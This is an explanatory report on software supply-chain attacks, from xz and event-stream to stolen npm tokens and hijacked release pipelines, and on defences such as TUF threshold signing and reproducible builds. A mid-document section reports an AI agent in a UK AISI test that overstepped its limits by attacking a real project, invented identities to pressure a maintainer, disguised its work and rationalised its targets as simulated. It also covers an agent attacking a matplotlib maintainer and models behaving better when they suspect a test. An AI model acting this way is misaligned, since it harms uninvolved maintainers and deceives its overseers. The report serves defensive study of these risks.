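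Przymus and Durieux think xz attracted the attacker partly because one developer ran it and its community was small, with about ten people active in its chat channel. Many other maintainers work under similar strain. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers, surveyed maintainers in mid-2024 and found that 60% were not paid for their work (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). Gooding (2024) reports in *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* that the survey had 437 respondents and that 60% had thought about quitting.

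When maintainers were asked why they had quit or considered quitting, 51% said they had lost interest, 44% mentioned burnout and 38% said the pay did not make the work worthwhile, according to SonarSource's *maintainer burnout is real*. Younger people are not replacing those who leave. Tidelift found that the share of maintainers under 26 fell from 25% in 2021 to 10% in 2024, while the share aged 46 to 65 rose from 11% to 21%.

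These figures come from people who chose to answer a survey, and they count maintainers rather than projects, so they do not show how many critical projects depend on one or two people. They do suggest that many maintainers would welcome an offer like Jia Tan's. Handovers are also often badly prepared. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) reports that maintainers' succession plans vary in quality.

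Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the effort needed for the slow, trust-building part of such an attack, since software can now produce routine fixes, documentation and translations in quantity. An AI agent has also since tried to pressure a maintainer.

Help for xz came after the backdoor had been planted. After its discovery, 322 people took part in the project's activity on GitHub, only five of whom had been active during the attack phase. A long-standing contributor from Gentoo became the second maintainer. GitHub had suspended both Collin's and Jia Tan's accounts, and it restored Collin's on April 2, 2024. Collin then had to review nearly three years of work, and he published clean releases on May 29.

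### Who was behind Jia Tan

The public record firmly ties the Jia Tan account to the backdoor. The account committed the payload, and its key signed the archives. Freund considered whether someone had taken over an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over several weeks. Collin found no sign of forged commit authorship.

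Much less is known about the people behind the account. Securelist reports that the only public clue to their location is a connection through a commercial privacy service in Singapore, and such services exist to hide a user's location. Some analysts looked for clues in the time zones recorded with commits, but Collin gives everyday explanations for these, such as that he and the account's user agreed to put a jointly written commit in his name.

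A researcher at the security company Huntress found that Jia Tan made the malicious commits at unusual times of day for the account. Securelist suggests that a second person may have used the account, that its usual owner may have been in a hurry, or that a team may have shared it. It also considers it possible that Jia Tan began as a genuine contributor and came under someone else's control only in early 2024. The 2022 pressure campaign is evidence against this, unless those complaints were a coincidence.

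The argument that a state was behind the backdoor rests on the operation's patience and skill. It took two years and five months, used several invented identities, and produced a backdoor that only its owner could use. But a well-funded criminal group or a determined individual could also have done this. Soon after the discovery, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated which it was. More than two years later, Mastronardi (2026) wrote in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that the operator had never been identified and perhaps never would be.

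## Other attacks on record, grouped by how the attacker got in

Jia Tan spent more than a year earning a maintainer's trust. Other attackers have skipped that work by stealing a maintainer's account or by taking control of the automated system that builds and publishes a project's releases. These routes overlap because attackers often use a stolen account to get into the publishing system.

### Project handover: event-stream

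Before xz, the best-known case of an attacker who gained control of a project by asking for it was event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him offering to maintain it, and Tarr gave them publishing rights.

In September 2018 the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a small package called flatmap-stream. Its first version was harmless, but a malicious one followed in early October. Developers were downloading event-stream about two million times a week, but the attacker was targeting only users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet built with it. The malicious code was encrypted and would decrypt only inside Copay, where it tried to steal coins. It circulated for about six weeks. In November, developers investigating a warning about an outdated encryption function traced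 it to flatmap-stream. Freund's discovery also began with a minor technical problem, slow logins.

Checking who published event-stream would not have stopped the attack, because right9ctrl was authorized to publish it. A provenance record for flatmap-stream might have exposed the attack, since the malicious version did not match the package's public source. But an attacker who expected that check could have put the malicious code in the public source too, and hoped that nobody would read such a small package.

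### Stolen maintainer accounts

Stealing a maintainer's access is much faster than waiting for a handover, and software can automate the theft. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm. It searched each infected machine for passwords and access tokens, which are codes that programs can use in place of passwords. When it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the other packages that the token's owner maintained. Developers who installed those versions could then have their own tokens stolen.

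Attacks under the Shai-Hulud name continued in 2026. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported in early August that an attacker had used one compromised GitHub account to spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages. A day earlier, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Amazon had attributed four attacks on npm to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean hacking group, and identified compromised maintainer accounts as the weakness. If Amazon is right, even state-backed groups, which could presumably carry out an operation as slow as the one against xz, use stolen accounts when these are enough.

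npm's own signatures offer no protection here, because the registry signs whatever an authorized account uploads.

An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 suggests that checks on the build can do more. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that gives programs access to more than a hundred language-model services through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that stores their keys for those services, so an intruder on one server can collect every key. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), the attackers stole an access token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM depended on, and used it to upload malicious versions to PyPI. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations and hundreds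 of thousands of automated build pipelines.

An attacker who uploads a file with a stolen token bypasses the project's build system, so they can't easily get a genuine provenance record for it. Users who required a record from the right build system would have had reason to reject such a file. After the March attack, LiteLLM announced a new release system with a separate repository for releases. In October, an attacker used the official release pipeline.

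### Captured publishing pipelines

Registries have tried to make upload tokens unnecessary through trusted publishing, in which a project tells the registry which automated workflow in which repository may publish its packages. Nobody then needs to keep a long-lived token that a thief could copy. On npm, the workflow also produces a provenance record. An attacker must now get the workflow to publish the malicious release, which then comes with a valid record.

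Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (August 28, 2026) described ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications. All ten had valid provenance, so a machine set to reject packages without it would still have installed any of them.

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK into an attack on dforge-mcp, an npm package for connecting AI models to outside tools. On September 9, an attacker spent 105 minutes using the maintainer's account, which could change the project's main code directly. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got access to the account, but suspects malware on a developer's machine.

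The attacker first edited three lines so that any change to the main code would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's approval. The first malicious release was faulty and broke the package's installation. The next contained GHAPPIER, a loader (a small program that fetches further malware). The loader took up one line in a 99-kilobyte file and led to a program for controlling the machine remotely. This release was the newest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. It did no harm when installed, only when the user started the package. CloudSEK found traces of GHAPPIER in at least 65 public repositories but no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organization.

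The provenance record for this release accurately listed the repository, the build service and the attacker's own commit, and it is still in a public log. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub or npm, and described everything the attacker did as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". The record gave users no warning, but an investigator could have used it to find exactly which change to examine. Trusted publishing had also made the maintainer's account more valuable to an attacker, because the registry accepted releases from the repository's workflow and anyone who could change the repository could therefore publish.

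CloudSEK recommends raising an alarm when someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this case, an alarm would have given the project 14 minutes to respond before the workflow could publish unattended. That is enough time for an automatic block, but probably not for a sleeping volunteer to wake up and respond.

### LiteLLM: one thief, two approvals

The dforge-mcp attacker faced no second reviewer. LiteLLM's pipeline did require an approval, and the attacker supplied that too.

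In May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but failed to revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and stole an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), reports three stolen GitHub tokens.

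*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows* (Zanki, 2026) found that workflows designed to steal secrets had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the malicious release, which left time to catch the intruder. On October 21 the official pipeline signed the malicious version, 1.107.0, and published it on PyPI and as a ready-to-run image on Docker, where many companies get their server software. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

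The Korean forum post gives the exposure times as 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on PyPI and 11:46 to 14:20 for the Docker images. The security company Wiz, cited by Martin, counted about 49,000 downloads in that time. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems often download the same package many times. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing Amazon cloud credentials stolen by the malware to see which AI models each account could use.

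Software can check that two accounts approved a change, but not that two people did. At LiteLLM, one intruder had several people's access, or at least enough to pass for several people. The approval would have been a better safeguard if the approver's credentials had been somewhere the intruder had not reached, such as on a hardware key that its owner must touch, and better still if the approver had been required to read the change.

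Both this release and the one with GHAPPIER were available for less than three hours, so users who wait a day before installing anything new would have avoided them. Waiting is an easy defense against thieves, who have to act before the real owner notices. It works badly against a patient attacker. Customers ran the infected versions of Orion for months, and the first backdoored release of xz was five weeks old when Freund published his findings. Waiting also delays urgent fixes.

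### An AI agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model tried something close to the xz attack on a real open-source project, although no one had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

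Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which had failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to a public software project unrelated to the test. The agent submitted a malicious change to the project and invented several people to vouch for it and press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent altered its earlier work to look harmless and kept trying.

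The maintainer refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a member of the public who suspected the code had also opened it in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

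AISI learned of the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Its staff then reviewed all the transcripts, more than 212,000 messages according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, and began scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behavior.

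The test conditions made the behavior easier. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous use, to measure what the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route into the simulated network anyway. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

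These conditions limit what we can infer from the incident about models in ordinary use. It is more direct evidence of maintainers' exposure, because the project and the pressure were real. The people behind Jia Tan needed months to assemble a group of strangers complaining on a mailing list. The AISI agent wrote the code, invented the supporters and composed their messages in at most four days. It did this badly enough for outsiders to notice, and it lacked Jia Tan's main asset, a record of useful work, though software can also produce one given time.

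AI agents have also pressured maintainers outside of tests. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected a change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

### The October follow-ups

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. With the GPT-5.6 Sol run added, this matches AISI's total of 10.

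Both organizations restarted the model from points in the original transcript, without real internet access, and edited what it had been told or had written. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this was due to a kind of momentum.

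AISI (2026) presented its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious change. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still went ahead in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

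A warning made a large difference in Anthropic's results and almost none in AISI's. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's effective edit came early, before the model had settled on a plan, while AISI's came when the malicious change was ready to submit.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, for reasons that did not support the conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found were for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", but do not know enough about the model's training to confirm the cause.

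Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether other models would do the same, and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
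| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's low figure is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the tool results were fabricated.

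Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5 in both studies, and XenoSpectrum points out that the two organizations explain this differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognized a test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of the simulated challenges, and the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate in experiments where the models can tell they are being tested. The difference matters to maintainers because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test offers no protection to a real project.

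### What the series cannot show

Among the cases where the attacker's route is known, theft is common and patient insiders are rare. The true proportions may differ, because the record contains only attacks that someone discovered.

Account thieves are easier to discover than insiders. The real owner of the account may notice a strange release, the malware often acts within hours, and security companies scan new packages for known kinds of malicious code. An insider can wait, write code that fits in and answer the bug reports themselves. Both event-stream and xz were discovered because someone investigated a minor technical oddity, and there may be similar backdoors that cause no such oddity.

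If attacks by patient insiders are discovered less often than other attacks, the record understates their share. Let *s* be the true share of attacks by patient insiders, *a* the chance that such an attack is discovered, and *b* the chance for any other attack. The share of insiders on record is then *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). Suppose, for illustration, that insiders carry out 20 of every 100 attacks, and that investigators discover 10% of those and 90% of the rest. The record would then contain 2 insider attacks and 72 others, so insiders would seem to account for under 3% of attacks instead of 20%. Nobody knows *a*, so *s* can't be calculated from the record.

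The true share could also be low. The xz operation took more than two years and, as far as anyone knows, whoever ran it never got to use the backdoor, whereas the thief at dforge-mcp needed less than two hours. Attackers who want passwords or cryptocurrency have little reason to spend years as an insider on one project. Doing so makes more sense when the target is valuable and hard to reach any other way.

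Even among the discovered attacks, the proportions depend on whether one counts campaigns, stolen accounts or infected packages. Shai-Hulud was one campaign that involved many stolen accounts and hundreds of infected packages, while xz is one case by any measure. Some cases are also hard to classify, because a dishonest maintainer can claim that someone stole their account. Freund at first had to consider whether someone had stolen Jia Tan's.

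## Threshold-signed updates: what the design guarantees

In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server Fedora used to sign its software. At about the same time, someone broke into a signing system at Red Hat and used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH. Red Hat believed the key never left the custom hardware that held it, but the signatures were as valid as if the intruder had stolen it. Neither organization had a safe way to tell users' machines to stop trusting its old key. Fedora vouched for its new key with the old one, which the intruder might have had.

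*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reports that wherever the update systems it examined used signed files, a single key's signature was enough. With threshold signing, an update is valid only if at least *k* of *n* named keyholders have signed it, so a thief with *k* − 1 keys cannot get a malicious file accepted. The paper's design, The Update Framework (TUF), grew out of the updater for the Tor private browser. It uses thresholds and also divides work among different sets of keys.

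### Four roles

TUF describes the files that users want in small signed files called metadata. Four roles sign the metadata, each with its own keys and threshold.

The **root** keys authorize all the others. Their holders sign a file that lists which keys are valid for each role and how many of them must sign. The first root file comes with the updater. Holders should keep root keys offline and use them rarely.

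Holders of **targets** keys sign a list with the name, size and hash of every file that users may install. They can also delegate, authorizing another set of keys to sign for some of the files. In a prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own delegated role, so that the developer of one library could not sign for another. To withdraw a delegation, the targets holders sign a new list without it.

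The **snapshot** keys sign a record of the current version number of every targets list, including delegated ones. Without this record, an attacker could combine this week's list for one package with last year's list for another.

The **timestamp** key signs a short statement, perhaps once a day, that contains the hash of the current snapshot file. A program has to sign it automatically, so the key sits on a networked machine, where it is easiest to steal. TUF therefore gives this key the least power.

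Every metadata file has an expiry date. Samuel and colleagues recommend a day or two for the timestamp file if mirrors copy the repository daily, and possibly several years for the root file. They think that thresholds matter most for the root and targets roles, where even a 2-of-2 rule helps, and that one key is enough for each of the other roles. They also warn small organizations against having more keys than they can store separately, since five keys on one laptop are about as safe as one key.

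### A client's update check

Suppose a machine has version 2.4.0 of an image library, and the project has just released 2.4.1, which closes a security hole. The Update Framework's specification has the updater go through these steps:

1. Load the root file it already trusts, then fetch and check any newer root files in order. Stop if the newest has expired.
2. Download the timestamp file. Check its signature, its expiry date, and that its version number is no lower than the last one seen.
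3. Download the snapshot file. Check that its hash matches the timestamp file, that enough snapshot keys have signed it, that it has not expired, and that no targets list has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
4. Download the targets list, check it in the same way, and follow any delegation to the entry for the library.
5. Download the library, up to the listed size, and compare its hash with the entry. Only then release the file for installation.

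An attacker who runs a mirror might offer a malicious file under the name 2.4.1. Its hash will not match the targets list, so step 5 fails. If the attacker changes the list to fit the file, the signatures on the list no longer match and step 4 fails.

In a rollback attack, the attacker offers version 2.3.0, which has a known vulnerability, together with the genuine metadata from the day of its release. The signatures are all valid, but the old timestamp file has a lower version number than the one the machine has stored, so the updater discards it. A newly installed machine has no stored numbers to compare, so only the expiry dates protect it.

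Comparing versions is easy to get wrong. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, built a signing system for robot software and tried 1,000 times to install an outdated version. Thirty-four attempts succeeded because stray spaces and pre-release suffixes caused the system to compare versions incorrectly. TUF avoids this problem by using whole-number versions in its metadata.

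In a freeze, the attacker keeps sending the newest timestamp file that the machine has already seen, so no update appears to be available. This works until the file expires, perhaps a day later, when the updater reports a possible freeze. The machine still can't get version 2.4.1 while the attacker controls its connection, but its owner can find out that something is wrong. An attacker who can also set back the machine's clock can make the freeze last longer.

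### What stolen keys are worth

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys. The table covers an attacker who has enough keys to meet the role's threshold and can answer the updater's requests, for example by running a mirror.

| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Freeze machines until other metadata expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing without further keys |
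| Targets | Nothing without further keys |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Freeze machines for longer, and combine files from different dates |
| Timestamp and targets | Freeze machines, but for no longer than with the timestamp key alone |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious files |
| Root | Everything, by naming their own keys for the other roles |

The table understates the value of the targets keys. Some projects let a program sign both the snapshot and the timestamp, and that program will presumably sign for any new targets list with valid signatures. A thief with enough targets keys could submit a malicious list and have the program sign the other two files. Samuel and colleagues accept that in automated systems the targets role may have almost full responsibility for what users install.

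If a thief has too few keys to meet a threshold, the root holders can replace the stolen ones by signing a new root file. When the root keys change, the new file needs enough signatures under both the old rule and the new one. For example, if the old file requires two signatures and the new one three, at least two keys listed in the old file and three listed in the new one must sign. A machine switched off for years can catch up by checking each root file in order until it reaches the current one.

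This fails if attackers steal a threshold of root keys, because they can sign a new root file too. The project then has to reach users some other way, and The Update Framework advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over affected machines.

### Three keys out of five

How much a threshold helps depends on whether the keys fail independently. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker steals any one key. If the thefts are independent, the probability that the attacker gets at least *k* of *n* keys is

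*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*. Take five keys, a threshold of three and, for illustration, *p* = 0.05. The chance of losing exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113. Four or five losses add about 0.00003, so *P* is about 0.0012. A single key would fail with probability 0.05, so the 3-of-5 rule is some 43 times safer.

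Now add a probability *c* = 0.02 of one shared cause that makes all the holders sign a bad file. The total becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*, or about 0.021. A single key exposed to the same shared cause would fail with probability 0.069, so the threshold now makes failure only about three times less likely. Raising it further barely helps:

| Signatures required, of five | Failure, independent thefts only | Failure, with shared cause | Holders who can block a release |
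|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.021 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.020 | 1 |

The shared cause might be a tampered file that all five receive from the same build machine. It could also be a flaw in the software that generated their keys, which is why Samuel and colleagues recommend using different kinds of keys and generating them with different software.

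The last column shows the drawback of a higher threshold, which is that fewer holders are needed to block a release. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can block a release by refusing to sign, because the remaining two are too few. In general, blocking a release takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders. They can block an urgent security fix as easily as a backdoor, and they need not be malicious, since a lost key has the same effect as a refusal.

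TUF lists the separate signatures, and the updater counts them. Key holders can instead produce one combined signature. *TALUS* (2026) describes how to do this with ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The result is an ordinary ML-DSA signature, so existing updaters can check it, but it doesn't reveal which holders took part. Each key can produce only about 8,000 to 16,000 signatures, which is plenty for software releases. The method is new, and a researcher found two ways to recover the key in an earlier version.

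### Uptane: separate approval for each car

A modern car contains many small computers, some with little memory and no reliable clock, and their software comes from several layers of suppliers. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), car makers typically sign this software through a chain of keys that starts from one root key. Someone who stole the root key could send malicious but validly signed software to cars on a large scale.

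*Uptane*, a 2016 paper by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, adapts TUF to cars by adding a director role. When a car identifies itself, the director, an online service, looks up the car's computers and signs a list of what each should install. Separately, the suppliers or the manufacturer use the targets role to sign a list of the software files. The car's more capable computers install a file only if it matches both lists. Someone who steals only the director's keys can't make these computers run new malicious code, but can tell them to install genuine files that don't work together, which might disable the car.

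The weaker computers in the car check only the director's list and rely on the main computer to compare it with the other list. If an attacker controls the main computer and also has the director's keys, the weaker ones will accept any update.

Uptane also makes freeze attacks harder by giving cars the time from an outside server. Each computer sends the manufacturer a signed report of what it has installed, so the manufacturer can notice when only part of an update has arrived. With extra storage, a computer can keep its working software until the new file has passed every check. The paper explicitly excludes attacks on a supplier's or manufacturer's build system.

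### CHAINIAC: servers that build before they sign

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) extends the signing rule to cover the build. The paper points out that an attacker may swap a compiled file before the developers sign it, and that the developers might then unknowingly sign the malicious version.

In CHAINIAC, each developer reviews the source code and signs a value computed from the hashes of the source and the compiled files. When enough developers have signed, the release goes to a group of independent servers. The servers check the developers' signatures against the project's policy. Some also compile the source and compare the result with the compiled files in the release. If enough servers agree, they produce one collective signature and add the release to a public log. The user's machine checks only the collective signature.

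The group needs at least 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* faulty or malicious ones, and 2*f* + 1 must sign. With seven servers, five must sign and two may be corrupt. Adding a release took each server between 5 and 30 minutes of processor time per package, almost all of it for compiling. Nikitin and colleagues estimated that a server rented for $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day.

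If their own compilers are trustworthy, these servers can catch a compiled file that doesn't match its source, but they can't tell whether the source is malicious. Nikitin and colleagues rely on the developers to check for that, and admit that even honest, competent developers may miss a backdoor that looks like a bug.

### Where TUF is in use

Flynn was the first company to adopt TUF, in 2014, and Docker followed a year later, according to The Update Framework's *Timeline*. *Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023) lists Docker Hub, Datadog and IBM among TUF's users, and mentions separate versions by Amazon and Google. Automotive Grade Linux, a code base found in millions of vehicles, includes Uptane.

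They also list PyPI, but this seems to be wrong. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed TUF for PyPI, and the Python community accepted the plan. The Python Software Foundation streamed a key-creation ceremony in October 2020, but EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024), a conference announcement from that July, says the plan had still not reached production. A further proposal would let developers sign their own packages, but Python's page on it says the community postponed discussing it until after PEP 458.

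The work involved caused part of the delay, but some people also doubted the benefit. In the forum thread on *PEP 458*, one critic objected that the plan would neither prevent nor identify a malicious package that someone had published legitimately. Another participant said they knew of no attack on PyPI's storage that TUF would have detected, whereas people uploaded malicious packages with "legitimate" metadata every day. The thefts at LiteLLM fit this objection, because TUF protects users if someone breaks into PyPI, but not if PyPI accepts a malicious release from a real account.

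Many developers rely on TUF indirectly through Sigstore, a service that lets them sign with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore uses TUF to protect the keys its certificates depend on, and held its key ceremony in June 2021, according to The Update Framework's *News*.

### How firms handle signatures

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 security practitioners from 13 organizations. All 18 said their final products carry signatures, but far fewer checked signatures earlier in the process. Four described rigorous checks on source code before a build, three checked signatures on outside packages in some form, and two, both from the same organization, checked the build's signature before deployment. One practitioner said that if a colleague stopped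 signing changes, "I don't think much would really happen." Another knew of no customer who verified the signatures on the company's software.

Ten of the 18 reported trouble with managing keys, more than any other problem. Sigstore partly addresses this. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners and found that Sigstore makes keys easier to handle, though privacy concerns, company organization and difficulty fitting it into existing tools still hold back adoption. Sigstore also moves the risk from the key to the account. Five keyholders who all log in through the same company system would again share a cause of failure.

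The two studies are not independent evidence. Both recruited through the organizers of the same cloud-computing conference, and the participants' listed roles and years of experience match so closely that most are probably the same people. The participants are also security specialists, many at firms that sell security tools, so ordinary firms may well check less than theirs do.

TUF partly solves the problem of unchecked signatures, because the updater checks them automatically. It can't make the signers check what they sign.

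### SolarWinds and xz as tests

If SolarWinds had required signatures from five employees, each would have received the same finished Orion file from the same build system. If they had approved it without building their own copies, all five would have signed the backdoor, and requiring more signers would not have helped. Samuel and colleagues treat an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to one who has the key. But they also assume that a project's internal processes are secure, so TUF's guarantees don't cover an attack like SUNSPOT.

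The defenders reply that each signer should build the file separately, as CHAINIAC's servers do. This would probably have worked against SUNSPOT, because the repository was clean and a build on an uninfected machine would have produced a different file. The signers' machines would have to be out of the attackers' reach, which may mean outside the company, since the attackers had administrator rights inside it. But outsiders normally can't build proprietary software, and participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a government meeting on software supply chains, noted that its customers have to trust the vendor. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that the vendor could show the source code only to outside builders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

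The xz attack is harder to stop with a threshold, because Jia Tan was a legitimate signer. *Beneath the Mask* reports that Jia Tan published the first backdoored version without prior review by other maintainers. A rule also requiring Lasse Collin's signature would at least have forced Jia Tan to ask for it. But Collin was overworked and trusted Jia Tan, so he might have signed without checking the release.

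A higher threshold would have needed more keyholders than xz had maintainers. The obvious candidates would have been active volunteers, but the attacker probably invented at least some of the accounts around the project. TUF does not count the same key twice, but one person can hold two keys, just as one intruder supplied both approvals at LiteLLM. Qin and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in their robot system, where a threshold protects against one malicious signer among several but not if all the trusted signers are malicious.

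Defenders would therefore give the signers different jobs. In Artemis, an extension of TUF by Moore and colleagues, the user's software can require both a maintainer and an unrelated party, such as a security scanning service, to approve a package. They calculate that its strictest settings would have stopped every attack in a published catalog of past attacks on update systems, compared with 14 to 59% for the best existing system. That result depends on the second party noticing the malicious code, and a scanner might have missed it in xz.

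*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes review by several people, provenance checks and test runs in an isolated environment, and argues that these would have kept the xz backdoor from being certified. The test runs are the weakest part of this argument, because a test would have had to imitate both the package build and the ordinary system start that the backdoor required. Review might also have failed, since Collin found most of Jia Tan's commits unobjectionable even when he knew what he was looking for.

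A second signer would have been more likely to catch the backdoor by regenerating the release archive from the repository than by reading the archive. The signer would have found that one helper file did not match, and could have refused to sign without judging Jia Tan's intentions. An attacker who expected this check would have had to put the activating script in the public repository, where more people might have read it.

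Such a rule is practical only if untampered builds produce identical files. When Nikitin and colleagues rebuilt 127 Debian packages in 2017, 20 did not match their published hashes, although nothing suggested tampering. A signer who refused every mismatch would have blocked about one package in six.

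## Reproducible builds: what independent rebuilding has shown

Two honest builds of the same source code often produce different files, so mismatches like those that Nikitin and colleagues found are weak evidence of tampering. A mismatch is more informative when the build is reproducible. Levsen (2026) gives the usual definition in *reproduce.debian.net*: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the artifact bit for bit. If rebuilding such a program produces a different file, something has changed, and someone can look for the cause.

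### Why honest builds differ

| Source of variation | How it changes the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the moment of the build into the file | Give the tools a fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| Time zone and language | Dates and sorted lists come out differently on machines with different settings | Use the same settings for every build |
| File order | Systems list a folder's files in different orders, and an archive keeps the order it received | Sort the names first |
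| Build path | The compiler records the folder in which it ran | Build in an agreed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Tool versions | Another version of the compiler translates the same code into different instructions | Record the exact versions and install those |
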